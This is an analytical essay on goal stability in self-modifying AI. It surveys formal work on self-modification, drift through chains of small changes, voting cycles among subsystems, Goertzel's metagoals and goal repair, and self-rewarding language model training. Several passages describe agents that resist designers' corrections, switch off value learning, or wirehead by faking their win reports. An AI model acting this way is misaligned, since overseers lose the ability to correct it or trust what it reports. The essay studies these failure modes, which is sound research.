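In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is, from modification. An agent benefits from a better algorithm for the rest of its existence, but a different goal would make it spend that time pursuing something it doesn't currently value. In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books and could turn into one that burns them. That change would be a disaster by the agent's present goal, so the agent has strong reason to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to milder changes. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists having checkers added to its goal because it would then play less chess.

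Omohundro allows three exceptions:

- The goal may refer to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function reads zero, it does best by setting that function to zero.
- Storing a complicated goal may be expensive, so the agent may delete portions it never expects to use.
- An agent may add a desire for costly revenge to its goal and reveal this to its opponents, so that they don't attack.

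He considers the first two unlikely in practice. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds cases of hardship. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one facing destruction might accept a goal that keeps part of the original.

In all these cases, the agent chooses the change according to its old goal, but afterwards it judges by its new one. An agent that adopted a desire for revenge to deter an enemy may therefore have no reason to give up that desire once the enemy has gone.

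### Three ways to score a new goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step, their agent takes an action in the world and chooses what will guide it from the next step on. This is a new policy in one version of the model and a new utility function in the other, where the policy changes to match. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and g is the discount factor (written α in the discussion of critics), so an agent's total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − g).

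Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have then. An ignorant agent scores the future by its current goal but assumes that it will keep following its current policy, whatever change it makes to itself. A realistic agent also uses its current goal, but predicts how it would act after the change.

Their example is a chess program that can exploit a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program plays one game per step, wins 60% of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that after the switch it moves carelessly and loses every game.

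| Agent | Value it assigns to keeping its goal | Value it assigns to switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent counts every future game as a 1, whatever the result. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can do no better, and they warn that standard reinforcement learning creates the same incentive. In their worst scenario, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its meaningless score. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% of its games whether or not it changes itself, so it may wreck itself by accident. Only the realistic agent predicts that the change would end its wins after the current game.

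Their main theorem says that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original goal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by that goal. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse than the current policy after some possible observation. The successor can't make up for this after other observations, because the current policy is already the best there. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so switching to this successor has strictly lower value than keeping the current policy, and an optimal agent rejects it. Any successor it does accept must act optimally at the next step, which includes choosing its own successor well, so the same argument applies to each later policy.

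Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that agents won't choose to change their utility functions under some usual assumptions. According to Everitt and colleagues, that proof covers only agents that change only for a strict gain, and it also holds for ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers realistic agents that break ties in any way, so such an agent may still adopt faster code that behaves the same. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

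### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, any goal is stable, including a bad one. If the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may also remove useful features. If the designers want its utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent has a reason to switch that learning off. It may also stop exploring, since experiments usually lower the utility it expects.

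An agent with a stable goal can still corrupt the evidence it uses to judge whether it has met that goal. The chess program could leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard software to report wins. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. He shows with two examples that such agents avoid deceiving themselves, but he doesn't prove it for a broad class.

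The proof also assumes that the goal neither rewards nor punishes modification itself, and that the environment doesn't respond to modification. Omohundro's exceptions all break at least one of these assumptions. For example, if an opponent reads the agent's new utility function and backs down, the environment has responded to the modification.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers an AI that lacks this knowledge. A more capable successor with a slightly different goal threatens the original AI just as a misaligned AI threatens people, so the original may have good reason not to improve itself at all.

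Even an exact copy of a goal may not preserve what the goal aims at. Suppose a paper-clip AI's utility function counts only the clips that this AI makes itself. If it builds a stronger AI with a copy of the function, the copy counts only the clips that the stronger AI makes. The two AIs would then compete for steel, even though the code for their utility functions is identical.

Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. If it can recognise the risk before it can align the improved version, he expects it to prefer waiting. Omohundro expects self-improvement to go ahead, but with great care, because its benefits last so long. For a system that changes one part at a time, both could be right about different parts. It's easier to check that a faster search routine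 returns the same answers than to check that a retrained network still interprets the goal the same way.

### How a small error of choice can grow

Real agents don't choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but let the agent fall slightly short. When it starts, its expected discounted utility is within e of the best possible. They prove that the expected loss from step t onwards, measured at step t, is at most the smaller of

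e/gᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − g)

In the proof, a loss of size d at step t counts for only gᵗ⁻¹d at the start, and the agent's error at the start is at most e, so d can be as large as e/gᵗ⁻¹. The loss can't exceed 1/(1 − g), because the agent never has more than that to lose.

Let e be 0.01 and g be 0.9. The most the agent can collect is 10, so its error is a thousandth of that. Suppose it considers a change that leaves its behaviour perfect up to step 66 and worthless from step 67 on. At step 67 the loss is 10, all that the agent could still collect. Discounted to step 1, the same loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. That is within the permitted error, so the agent may accept the change. A long series of small changes could also cause this loss, but it isn't necessary.

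Heavier discounting makes this happen sooner. With the same e, the bound reaches its maximum at step 9 if g is 0.5 and at step 918 if g is 0.99.

Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care that much less about later steps, they never lose more than 0.01 by their own standard. But they may have added the discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, in which case step 67 matters to them as much as step 1.

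The bound is also an average over possible outcomes. Suppose a signal has a 0.001 probability of arriving at the first step and, if it arrives, turns the agent into one that scores nothing afterwards. This change lowers the agent's score by 9 if the signal arrives, but by only 0.009 on average. An agent with an error of 0.01 may accept this change too, even though it could make the agent useless almost immediately.

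### Errors that stay the same size

An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong values behaves differently. Suppose its utility function is never off by more than 0.01 in any situation, and its discount factor is 0.9. Its estimate of a plan's total value is then off by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. As with the critic's errors, it can overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one, so it loses at most 0.2. For a maximum error e and discount factor g, the loss is at most 2e/(1 − g).

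Suppose the agent's beliefs are slightly wrong, so that its probability for any set of possible next observations is off by at most e = 0.01. The limit is then 2/(1 − g) − 2/(1 − g(1 − e)), or about 1.65.

| Measured at step | Limit on loss from imperfect choice | From wrong values | From wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
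| 67 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |

The last two columns stay constant because such an agent still optimises exactly. The theorem for realistic agents implies that each successor acts optimally by the same slightly wrong values and beliefs, so the error stays the same size. Tětek and colleagues show that using too short a horizon also causes a loss that doesn't grow.

Designers still can't ignore mistakes in values, because the result holds only if the error is small in every situation. A utility function fitted to familiar cases could be far off in unfamiliar ones.

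All these figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues construct agents that come within a factor of g of the growing bound, but they stress their results don't imply that every such agent will do this badly. In their model, the agent can make any modification at any time, and nobody can correct it. The model also limits only the size of errors, so an agent whose errors were random and mostly harmless might do much better. They ask whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself, though its reasoning about that would be imperfect too.

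The loss grows because the agent approves the successor once, based on a discounted total calculated from the start. Requiring every successor to be within 0.01 of the best in every situation it might reach would prevent this, but that is far harder to test than a single total.

### When no single goal does the judging

In these models, one utility function evaluates a complete replacement of the agent's policy or goal. A system that changes part by part may have no such function. Suppose a policy changes to score higher with its evaluator, and the evaluator changes to fit what the policy does. If both have moved a little in the same direction, they still fit each other, and neither score shows a loss. They behave like the two numbers with ab = 1, which stayed wherever errors had carried them. The argument about goal preservation applies only if some part keeps evaluating by the old goal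 after the others have moved.

Even if every part has a clear goal and defends it, their joint decisions may not. Suppose three parts vote on whether the system should pursue goal A, B or C, and two votes are enough for a change:

| Part | Prefers most | Next | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If the system starts with A, parts 2 and 3 vote to replace it with C. Parts 1 and 2 then replace C with B, and parts 1 and 3 replace B with A. Each part's preferences are consistent and a majority approves every change, but the goal keeps cycling through A, C and B. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

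Foresight made the single agent safe, but it doesn't resolve this case. Part 3 likes C best and B least, so it should block the move from A to C if it expects B to come next and stay, but support the move if it expects C to stay. The parts that could block the next two moves face the same choice, so each move goes ahead exactly when the next one doesn't. This is impossible with three moves in a circle, because the first move would have to both happen and not happen.

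Requiring all three parts to agree would stop the cycle. Part 1 would veto any move away from A, part 2 any move away from B, and part 3 any move away from C. The system would then keep whichever goal it began with, even if that goal was a mistake.

Omohundro says that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. A system with circular preferences wastes resources, and others can exploit it, so a self-improving system has a reason to replace such preferences with a single utility function. Avoiding waste seems a plausible reason to stop cycling, but settling on A, B or C would end the waste equally well, so this reason doesn't determine which goal the system ends up protecting.

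It may also be hard to find one function that adequately represents all the parts. Eckersley notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that utility functions run into difficulty when there are several independent objectives that cannot be reduced to one another.

The argument for goal preservation therefore holds in a divided system only under fairly narrow conditions. Either the parts must share one measure and use its current version to judge any change to it, or a part that keeps the original goal must be able to veto changes.

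### A metagoal that limits change

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants to make goals stable without relying on parts that can't change, because he expects a highly capable system's adaptable parts to find ways around fixed ones. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes a metagoal, a goal about how other goals may change. It tells the system to make each change of goal smaller than the last by at least a fixed factor c below 1:

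distance(next goal, current goal) < c × distance(current goal, previous goal)

If the system can keep each change to its goal no larger than c times the previous one, for some fixed c below 1, the goal settles, because the sizes of the changes add up to a finite total. That total can still be large. If the first change has size 1, the goal can end up as far as 1/(1 − c) from its start, which is 2 for c = 0.5 and 10 for c = 0.9.

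The metagoal doesn't necessarily make the whole system's update a contraction on average, though Goertzel argues that it does. A contraction brings any two starting states closer together. Suppose one system's goal is a number that goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and another's goes from 100 to 101, 101.5, 101.75 and so on towards 102. Both obey a metagoal with c = 0.6, but they stay 100 apart. A contraction would be worse for preserving goals, because it would take both systems to the same place, as happened when ab was 0.5, and erase the goal each began with.

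Random disturbances can also make the goal drift. Goertzel expects them to keep the goal fluctuating slightly, like a damped spring in a noisy environment. But the metagoal resists movement as friction does, without pulling the goal back to any particular place, so small changes can add up, as they did when ab was 1. Faithfulness to a person's latest commitments would have had the same weakness in the model of reflective equilibrium.

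He also describes versions in which the metagoal itself, and even the measure of distance between goals, can change. An unsuitable measure could hide continuing drift. If it counts differences between extreme goals as smaller than differences between moderate ones, a goal can become more extreme forever while each change measures smaller than the last. In another version, which he calls moderated goal evolution, the system aims for a target amount of variation in its goals instead of trying to keep them fixed.

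Goertzel calls his mathematics semi-formal and only sketches the proofs. He lists seven ways the argument could fail, including rare catastrophes, a poor measure of distance, oscillation between several stable goals, and a gradual weakening of the metagoal's influence.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes a related design called MetaMo, which updates goals together with a second set of internal variables and imposes a contraction condition on the joint update. MetaMo balances two overarching goals, one for continuity and safety and the other for growth and openness to revision.

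### Goals that other parts rebuild

A later paper, Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), drops the focus on limiting changes and asks what happens if someone deletes the explicit statement of a system's goal. He says the system merely stores the goal if the goal disappears with the statement, but possesses it if the system's memories, habits of inference and repair processes rebuild something that works in roughly the same way and again controls what the system does. People seem to possess honesty in this sense, since it doesn't depend on one sentence in the head.

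Goertzel claims that for most present AI systems, nothing would happen after the deletion. This seems too strong for language models trained towards certain values, because training leaves those values partly in the weights. In Stroganov's experiment, a model that cut helpfulness from its own prompt may well have stayed helpful.

The theory uses a number to measure how far the system is from securely possessing its goal. Normal operation must lower this number, and damage may raise it only in proportion to the amount of damage. Suppose that repair halves the number between modifications, and that each modification, together with ordinary wear, adds at most 1. If the number starts at 0, it never goes above 2, however many modifications there are. If repair instead removes a fixed 0.9 each time while modification and wear add 1, the number grows by 0.1 per round without limit.

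A system can safely make larger changes if it has more time for repair between them. If the reading halves three times between modifications, each change can add 1.75 without pushing the reading above 2. Goertzel therefore wants the checkpoint that approves modifications to compare each change with the system's current ability to recover, and to refuse some changes that it would allow in a healthier system. He argues that without repair, values fade through forgetting and corruption even if there is a checkpoint, while repair without a checkpoint can fail after a single change that is too big.

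The order in which repair rules run also matters. It can vary with which memories survive, and two sequences might rebuild different values from the same damage. Goertzel says that developers can check for this mechanically, because the rules can interfere with each other in only finitely many ways. Repair also competes with other processes for computing resources, so an attacker could weaken a goal without altering it directly, by denying those resources to the processes that restore it.

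How well repair prevents drift depends on what it restores the goal to. Suppose ten parts each hold a copy of the goal as a number, each copy picks up an independent error of typical size s every round, and repair then resets all ten to their average. Damage to any one copy then has little effect. But the average still drifts, typically by 10s after 1,000 rounds, compared with about 32s for a single unrepaired copy. Repair from the other parts slows drift in this case but doesn't stop it. To stop it, the system would have to restore the goal from something that doesn't change with the parts, which rules out memories the system can edit.

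Goertzel proposes to test this by copying a system into a sandbox, damaging the goal there, and timing its recovery. The damage could be deleting the goal's statement, erasing the memories that support it, or cutting its links to action. The results should then predict how the system recovers from kinds of damage that were not in the original measurements. He plans to use OmegaClaw agents, which *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (Goertzel, 2026) describes as language models combined with a knowledge graph for long-term memory. *Goals That Grow Back* reports no such measurements and says the experiments will come soon.

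In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel tells an anecdote about an OmegaClaw agent called Max. Max was given a mathematical paper on honesty, applied it to its own past behaviour, and then modified itself accordingly. The anecdote is not evidence that Max's values would recover from damage, because nobody deliberately damaged them and there was no comparison system.

A reader's comment below Goertzel's essay raises the most serious objection. The dial measures any movement away from the current goal, whether damage or a justified correction causes it. A system that securely holds a bad goal could therefore treat its developers' correction as damage and restore the old goal. Everitt's realistic agent also resists correction, but its designers would at least know which utility function to replace. If many parts can rebuild the goal, the designers would have to change all of them before the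 repair processes undid their work.

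## Chains of changes that are each approved

An agent that would refuse any large change to its goal may still accept a series of small ones. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. But a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by only 1% looks like a good deal, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity.

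Gandhi might decide that five pills are safe and six are not. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill, and he is willing to go down to 90%. If every version accepts a successor who is 5% more violent, Gandhi eventually kills everyone he meets.

A system can have one limit on how far a single step may change its goal and another on how far the final goal may be from its current one. Suppose we measure a goal's distance from the original on a scale from 0 to 1. Every version approves a successor within 0.05 of itself and rejects any final goal more than 0.3 from its own. Six steps of 0.05 take the goal to 0.30. The seventh takes it to 0.35, which the original would have rejected, but the version approving this step is already at 0.30 and accepts final goals up to 0.60. After 20 steps the goal is at 1. A monitor that compared each version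 only with the one before it would report a change of 0.05 every time. These steps all go the same way because the system has a motive for making them, unlike the random errors that moved the state when ab was 1.

### Foresight and commitment

Suppose that each version of Gandhi asks where a pill will eventually lead. There are 100 pills, enough to remove his reluctance completely. Each version is happy to end up as many as five pills further on, but would rather stop than end up six or more further on. We can work out what happens by starting from the last pill:

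- A version that has taken 95 or more pills takes all the rest, because the end is at most five pills away.
- The version at 94 refuses, because one more pill would lead to 100.
- The versions from 89 to 93 therefore go on to 94, and the version at 88 refuses.

The stopping points are six pills apart, and the lowest is 4. The original Gandhi takes four pills and stops.

Foresight works here, but it costs him the fifth million, and where he stops depends on how many pills exist, which seems irrelevant. With 98 pills he would take two, and with 96 he would take none. If he doesn't know how many there are, he can't work backward from the last one. Every version of him also has to predict the later ones correctly. If the version who has taken four pills takes a fifth by mistake, the versions after him go on to ten.

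Alexander suggests that Gandhi could instead commit to a limit, either by swearing to take only five pills or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He then collects the full five million. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the game theorist Thomas Schelling. The limit is arbitrary, but it works because everyone involved treats it as special.

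The fence is hard to enforce because it has to bind someone who wants to move it. Gandhi at 95% would like to make the same kind of commitment at 90% instead. The threat loses its force if the changes make him care less about his possessions. A fixed limit also blocks good changes, including those whose value only a later version could recognise.

Sometimes judges lose their votes even though their opinions haven't changed. In another of Alexander's examples, 49% of a country are atheists who want to ban religion, and 51 small religions have 1% of the population each. If each religion supports banning its rivals, the atheists can ban them one at a time. After three bans, the atheists outnumber the remaining believers by 49 to 48 and can ban the rest without help. The religions could have prevented this by agreeing at the start to defend one another. A self-modifying system faces a similar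 risk if some of the changes it approves remove or weaken the parts that would have opposed later ones.

### Steps that a majority approves

When a system's state can vary in two or more dimensions, requiring a majority for every change may give no protection, even if the judges and their preferences stay the same.

Suppose a state is a point on a plane. Three parts have ideal points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and each part's score falls as the state gets further from its ideal. Parts 1 and 2 both have their ideals on the horizontal axis. Reflecting the state in that axis would leave its distance from both ideals unchanged, so a move that stops just short of the mirror image brings it slightly closer to both. They approve the move, however much it harms part 3. The other two pairs can do the same with the lines that join their ideals:

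| Step | New state | Approved by | Distance from part 1's ideal | From part 2's | From part 3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | | 4.24 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| 1 | (3, −2.9) | 1 and 2 | 4.17 | 7.58 | 13.24 |
| 2 | (−2.9, −2.9) | 1 and 3 | 4.10 | 13.22 | 13.22 |
| 3 | (12.8, 12.8) | 2 and 3 | 18.10 | 13.10 | 13.10 |
| 4 | (12.8, −12.7) | 1 and 2 | 18.03 | 13.00 | 26.06 |
| 5 | (−12.7, −12.7) | 1 and 3 | 17.96 | 26.01 | 26.01 |
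| 6 | (22.6, 22.6) | 2 and 3 | 31.96 | 25.88 | 25.88 |

After six approved steps, the state is more than three times as far from every part's ideal as it was at the start. Another three steps would add 9.8 to each coordinate, and the state could keep moving away without limit. All three parts would vote to return to the start at (3, 3), and the cycle could then repeat.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that this is the normal case. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), he considered voters who judge options by distance, as the three parts do. He showed that if every state loses to some other state, a chain of majority-approved steps leads from any state to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he extended the result to nearly all states under much more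 general preferences. The chain can even end at a state that everyone likes less than some alternative.

Results in Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain why. From any state, some approved step leads further from the middle of the group, and a chain of such steps can go as far out as we like. Once the chain is far enough out, any given target nearer the middle wins a vote against the current state, so the chain can jump to it.

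### When one state beats the rest

The exception is a condition that the economist Charles Plott published in 1967. A median line is a line with at most half of the ideal points on each side. With an odd number of parts, a state is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. This happens, for example, when one part's ideal is at that state and the other parts' ideals form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. In *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (1980), McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar prove a version for a continuous spread of voters and describe the condition as very restrictive.

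With three parts, an unbeaten state exists only if their ideal points lie on a straight line, and it is then the middle ideal point. In the triangle, each side is a median line, and the three sides share no common point.

If the condition does hold, one state beats another exactly when it is closer to the unbeaten state. The majority therefore ranks states by their distance from the unbeaten one, although individual parts can still lose from a change the majority approves.

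### How far a chain is likely to go

Moving one ideal point very slightly can break Plott's condition, and by McKelvey's theorem, a chain can then go anywhere. Feld and colleagues show that this sudden change is misleading, using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its radius r is zero when an unbeaten state exists and small when one nearly does. An approved step can move the state at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. For the triangle, r is about 2.9, and the third step in the table moves the state outward by 5.7, close to the maximum of 5.9.

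Small steps are much less effective at moving a chain outward. The paper's bounds imply that a step of length s adds at most 2rs to the squared distance from the centre. If r is 1 and no step can be longer than 6, a chain that starts at the centre needs at least 75 steps to get 30 units away. Without the cap on length, the limit of 2r per step would allow it in 15. Feld and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that in two dimensions a cap on step length eventually stops outward movement altogether.

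Foresight helps here too. If the parts know the whole sequence of votes in advance and vote strategically, the result can't be more than 4r further out than the start. If the original state competes in the final vote, the limit is 2r. In the example, (3, 3) would beat (22.6, 22.6) in a final vote by three votes to none.

The theorem therefore shows what a clever proposer could achieve if it knew every part's preferences and the parts voted for even tiny gains. It doesn't show where an ordinary process tends to go. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters. Moving towards the centre is also always easy, so a system with random proposals would probably stay near the middle. I would worry more about a system in which one part writes the proposals, has learned which ones pass, and gains from a particular result.

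Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, responded to McKelvey by having voters decide one dimension at a time. In the triangle, the three parts prefer 0, 10 and 0 for the first coordinate, so a majority settles on 0. The second coordinate settles on 0 in the same way, and the state stops at (0, 0), which is part 1's ideal. Parts 2 and 3 would both prefer (3, 3), but getting there requires changing both coordinates at once. Changing only one coordinate at a time trapped the parts in a bad state in Warga's example, but here it stops the state from wandering.

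The result depends on how we divide the state into dimensions. If the parts vote on the sum of the coordinates and then on their difference, the middle values are 10 and 0, and the state stops at (5, 5). So whoever chooses which questions the parts vote on separately can decide which state wins.

### Requiring every part to agree

As in the vote on goals A, B and C, requiring every part to agree rules out cycles, because no part's score ever falls, but it can also stop change very early. Every move from a point in the triangle takes the state further from at least one corner, so a system that starts at (3, 3) or (9, 0) never changes. From (9, 0), part 2 would veto a move to (3, 3), although it would bring the state about 5 units closer to part 1's ideal and 6 closer to part 3's.

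*Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting* (Slutsky, 1979) describes a family of rules, ranging from simple majority to unanimity, that compare the number of voters on each side. With only three parts, however, any rule stricter than two votes out of three requires all three.

Unanimity also protects each part only as judged by the score it has at the time. If three copies of Gandhi had to agree on each pill, and all three took it together, they would approve every pill in the chain.

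### Rules that would vote to keep themselves

A system may also be able to change its approval rule. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a rule self-stable if a society that uses it would not vote to replace it. In their model, a change passes if at least s of n voters support it. Voters choose s before they know what the future proposals will be. Each voter knows only how likely they are to favour a change, and scores 1 if the decision is the one they want and 0 otherwise. Voters who are more likely to favour change prefer a lower s.

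Some societies have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three favour change with probability 1/2, one with probability 3/8 and one with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of 2, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4.

| Current threshold | Who wants to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five want to raise it | changes |
| 2 | the fourth and fifth want 3 | changes, since two votes are enough |
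| 3 | the first three want 2 | changes, since three votes are enough |
| 4 | the first four want 3 | changes, since four votes are enough |
| 5 | all five want to lower it | changes |

From 2 the threshold goes to 3, and from 3 it can go back to 2, so the rule itself can cycle.

The remedy is a separate, stricter rule for changing the rule. Majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for any change to that rule, is self-stable in every society. Majority rule always satisfies the larger group, so it maximises the voters' total expected score. If a different threshold would benefit some voters, it would therefore make someone else worse off, and that person will veto it. Requiring two-thirds to change the rule isn't always enough. In a society of 16 where 11 voters nearly always want change and five almost never do, the 11 would vote to lower the threshold, and they are just over two-thirds.

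The opposite arrangement is a strict rule that can be changed under a looser one. California required a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour. A strict test for new code gives equally little protection if the system can rewrite that test by passing a looser one.

Self-stability concerns only the voting rule, though. Barberà and Jackson's voters choose between two options at a time, and the model doesn't cover chains of decisions. A system could keep majority rule forever and still move across the plane through a series of majority votes, as McKelvey described.

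### Improvement when the judge changes with the state

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked when a chain of improvements can lead back to its start if each step also changes the preferences used to judge the next one. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) studies people whose tastes depend on what they have been consuming. In an improvement sequence, a person prefers each new state to the previous one, judging by the tastes they formed in the previous state.

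His main condition is that preferences are adaptive, meaning that people who prefer a new state before they move to it still prefer it once they are used to it. Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris still prefers Paris after settling there. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005), he calls preferences anti-adaptive if the state a person has left becomes more attractive. A person who always prefers the other city can go back and forth forever, and every move is an improvement by their preferences at the time.

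Adaptive preferences alone don't prevent longer cycles. Suppose a person ranks three states, from best to worst, as B, A, C when living in A, as C, B, A when living in B, and as A, C, B when living in C. The person moves from A to B to C and back to A without ever regretting a move. The same rankings would produce a voting paradox if three voters each held one of them.

A stronger assumption rules out such cycles. Suppose that satisfaction can be measured on a single scale across different tastes, and that each state produces the tastes under which it scores highest. Each move then raises satisfaction by the old tastes, and adjusting to the new state can't lower it. Satisfaction after adjustment rises with every step, so the chain can't return to an earlier state. No set of numbers for the three-state example could meet this assumption.

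von Weizsäcker also proves the result without such a scale, for goods that vary continuously. People must prefer having more of everything, and their preferences must meet some further regularity conditions. One of these is that if a chain leads from x to z through y, some mixture of x and z could replace y as the middle step. He proves a converse as well. If no chain circles, and a steady budget leads to the same choices whatever tastes the person began with, preferences are adaptive and a single function rises along every chain.

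This is useful to economists because it gives "progress" a meaning even when tastes change. But a chain of changes that never cycles may never return to the original goal. Gandhi's preferences are adaptive in this sense, since each pill makes him more comfortable with having taken it. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer a path of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know it will change what they want. That seems reasonable for food or housing, but the original Gandhi would reject it, because he can approve of the first pill and still be horrified by the hundredth.

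## What happens when language models and their judges are trained together

In von Weizsäcker's model, people judge each move by tastes that their last move gave them. Developers can train language models in a similar loop. A model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones picked. Often the same model is also the judge, so the answers it picks in one round also affect how it judges the next.

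Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced this version of the loop. They argued that a frozen judge can hold a model back, because the judge doesn't improve during training. Their model, Llama 2 70B, graded its own answers. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Over three rounds, the model got better at both following instructions and grading.

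*EvoLM* (2026) describes another version, which alternates between training the model and training a second part that writes the grading criteria. The judge that applies those criteria stays frozen.

### Gains that stop after a few rounds

The early gains didn't last much beyond three rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that trained on a language model's verdicts. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, its win rate was 20.3% after one round, 21.8% after two and 16.9% after three. The paper's own method also did worse in its third round. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that using the same prompts in every round may have caused the declines.

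The judge can get worse as well. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) measured how often a self-rewarding Llama 3 model agreed with human graders. Agreement rose from 62.8% before training to 64.1% after two rounds, fell to 60.2% after three, and was 61.5% after four. These differences are small, and four rounds are far too few to establish an oscillation, but they show that a judge that improves at first may not keep improving.

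*CREAM* (2024) tries to make the loop steadier by comparing the current judge's rankings with those of the previous round's judge. Training then relies mainly on pairs that both judges rank the same way. This should filter out erratic verdicts, but it's a weak defence against slow drift, because a gradually changing judge's rankings will nearly always match those of the previous version, just as each version of Gandhi approved of the next.

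### Confidence without accuracy

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that one form of the loop settles. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, so more probable answers get higher rewards. A penalty discourages large changes from one round to the next. Without sampling error, the best update raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + β and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

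Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If β is 1, each round squares the odds, so the first answer's probability rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, 96% and 99.8%. The likelier answer's probability approaches 100% whether or not that answer is right, though more slowly if β is smaller.

Fu and colleagues track a number κ, which is 1 divided by the probability of the model's likeliest answer, averaged over prompts. A κ of 100 might mean that the favourite answer typically has a probability of only 1%. They show that after T rounds

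κ ≤ U + qᵀ(κ₀ − U)

where κ₀ is the starting value, U is a limit that doesn't depend on it, and q is less than 1. If κ₀ is 100, U is 2 and q is 0.1, the bound falls to 11.8, then 2.98, then about 2.1. The proof assumes that the favourite answer always keeps some minimum probability and a clear lead over its rivals.

They describe this as overcoming a poor starting point. That's true for a model that starts out unsure, but not for one that starts out wrong, because the exact update never changes which answer the model gives the highest probability.

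An experiment on school mathematics gives an example of this kind of settling. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones and trained on its verdicts. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In five-round runs, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed with all three random seeds.

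When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate stayed in line with it, so the training itself didn't cause the problem. Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after self-training. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three did, passed 55% of them, up from 44%.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so its upper limit is lower when a model is mostly right. When the same model wrote out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy on a related test, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points.

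Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the one it's grading. This cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%, and when Zhou used this judge for training, the errors didn't return. The remedy is good for problems the judge can solve on its own. But a question about what to value may have no solution that the judge can reach that way, and a judge that answers it first will just rely on its current values.

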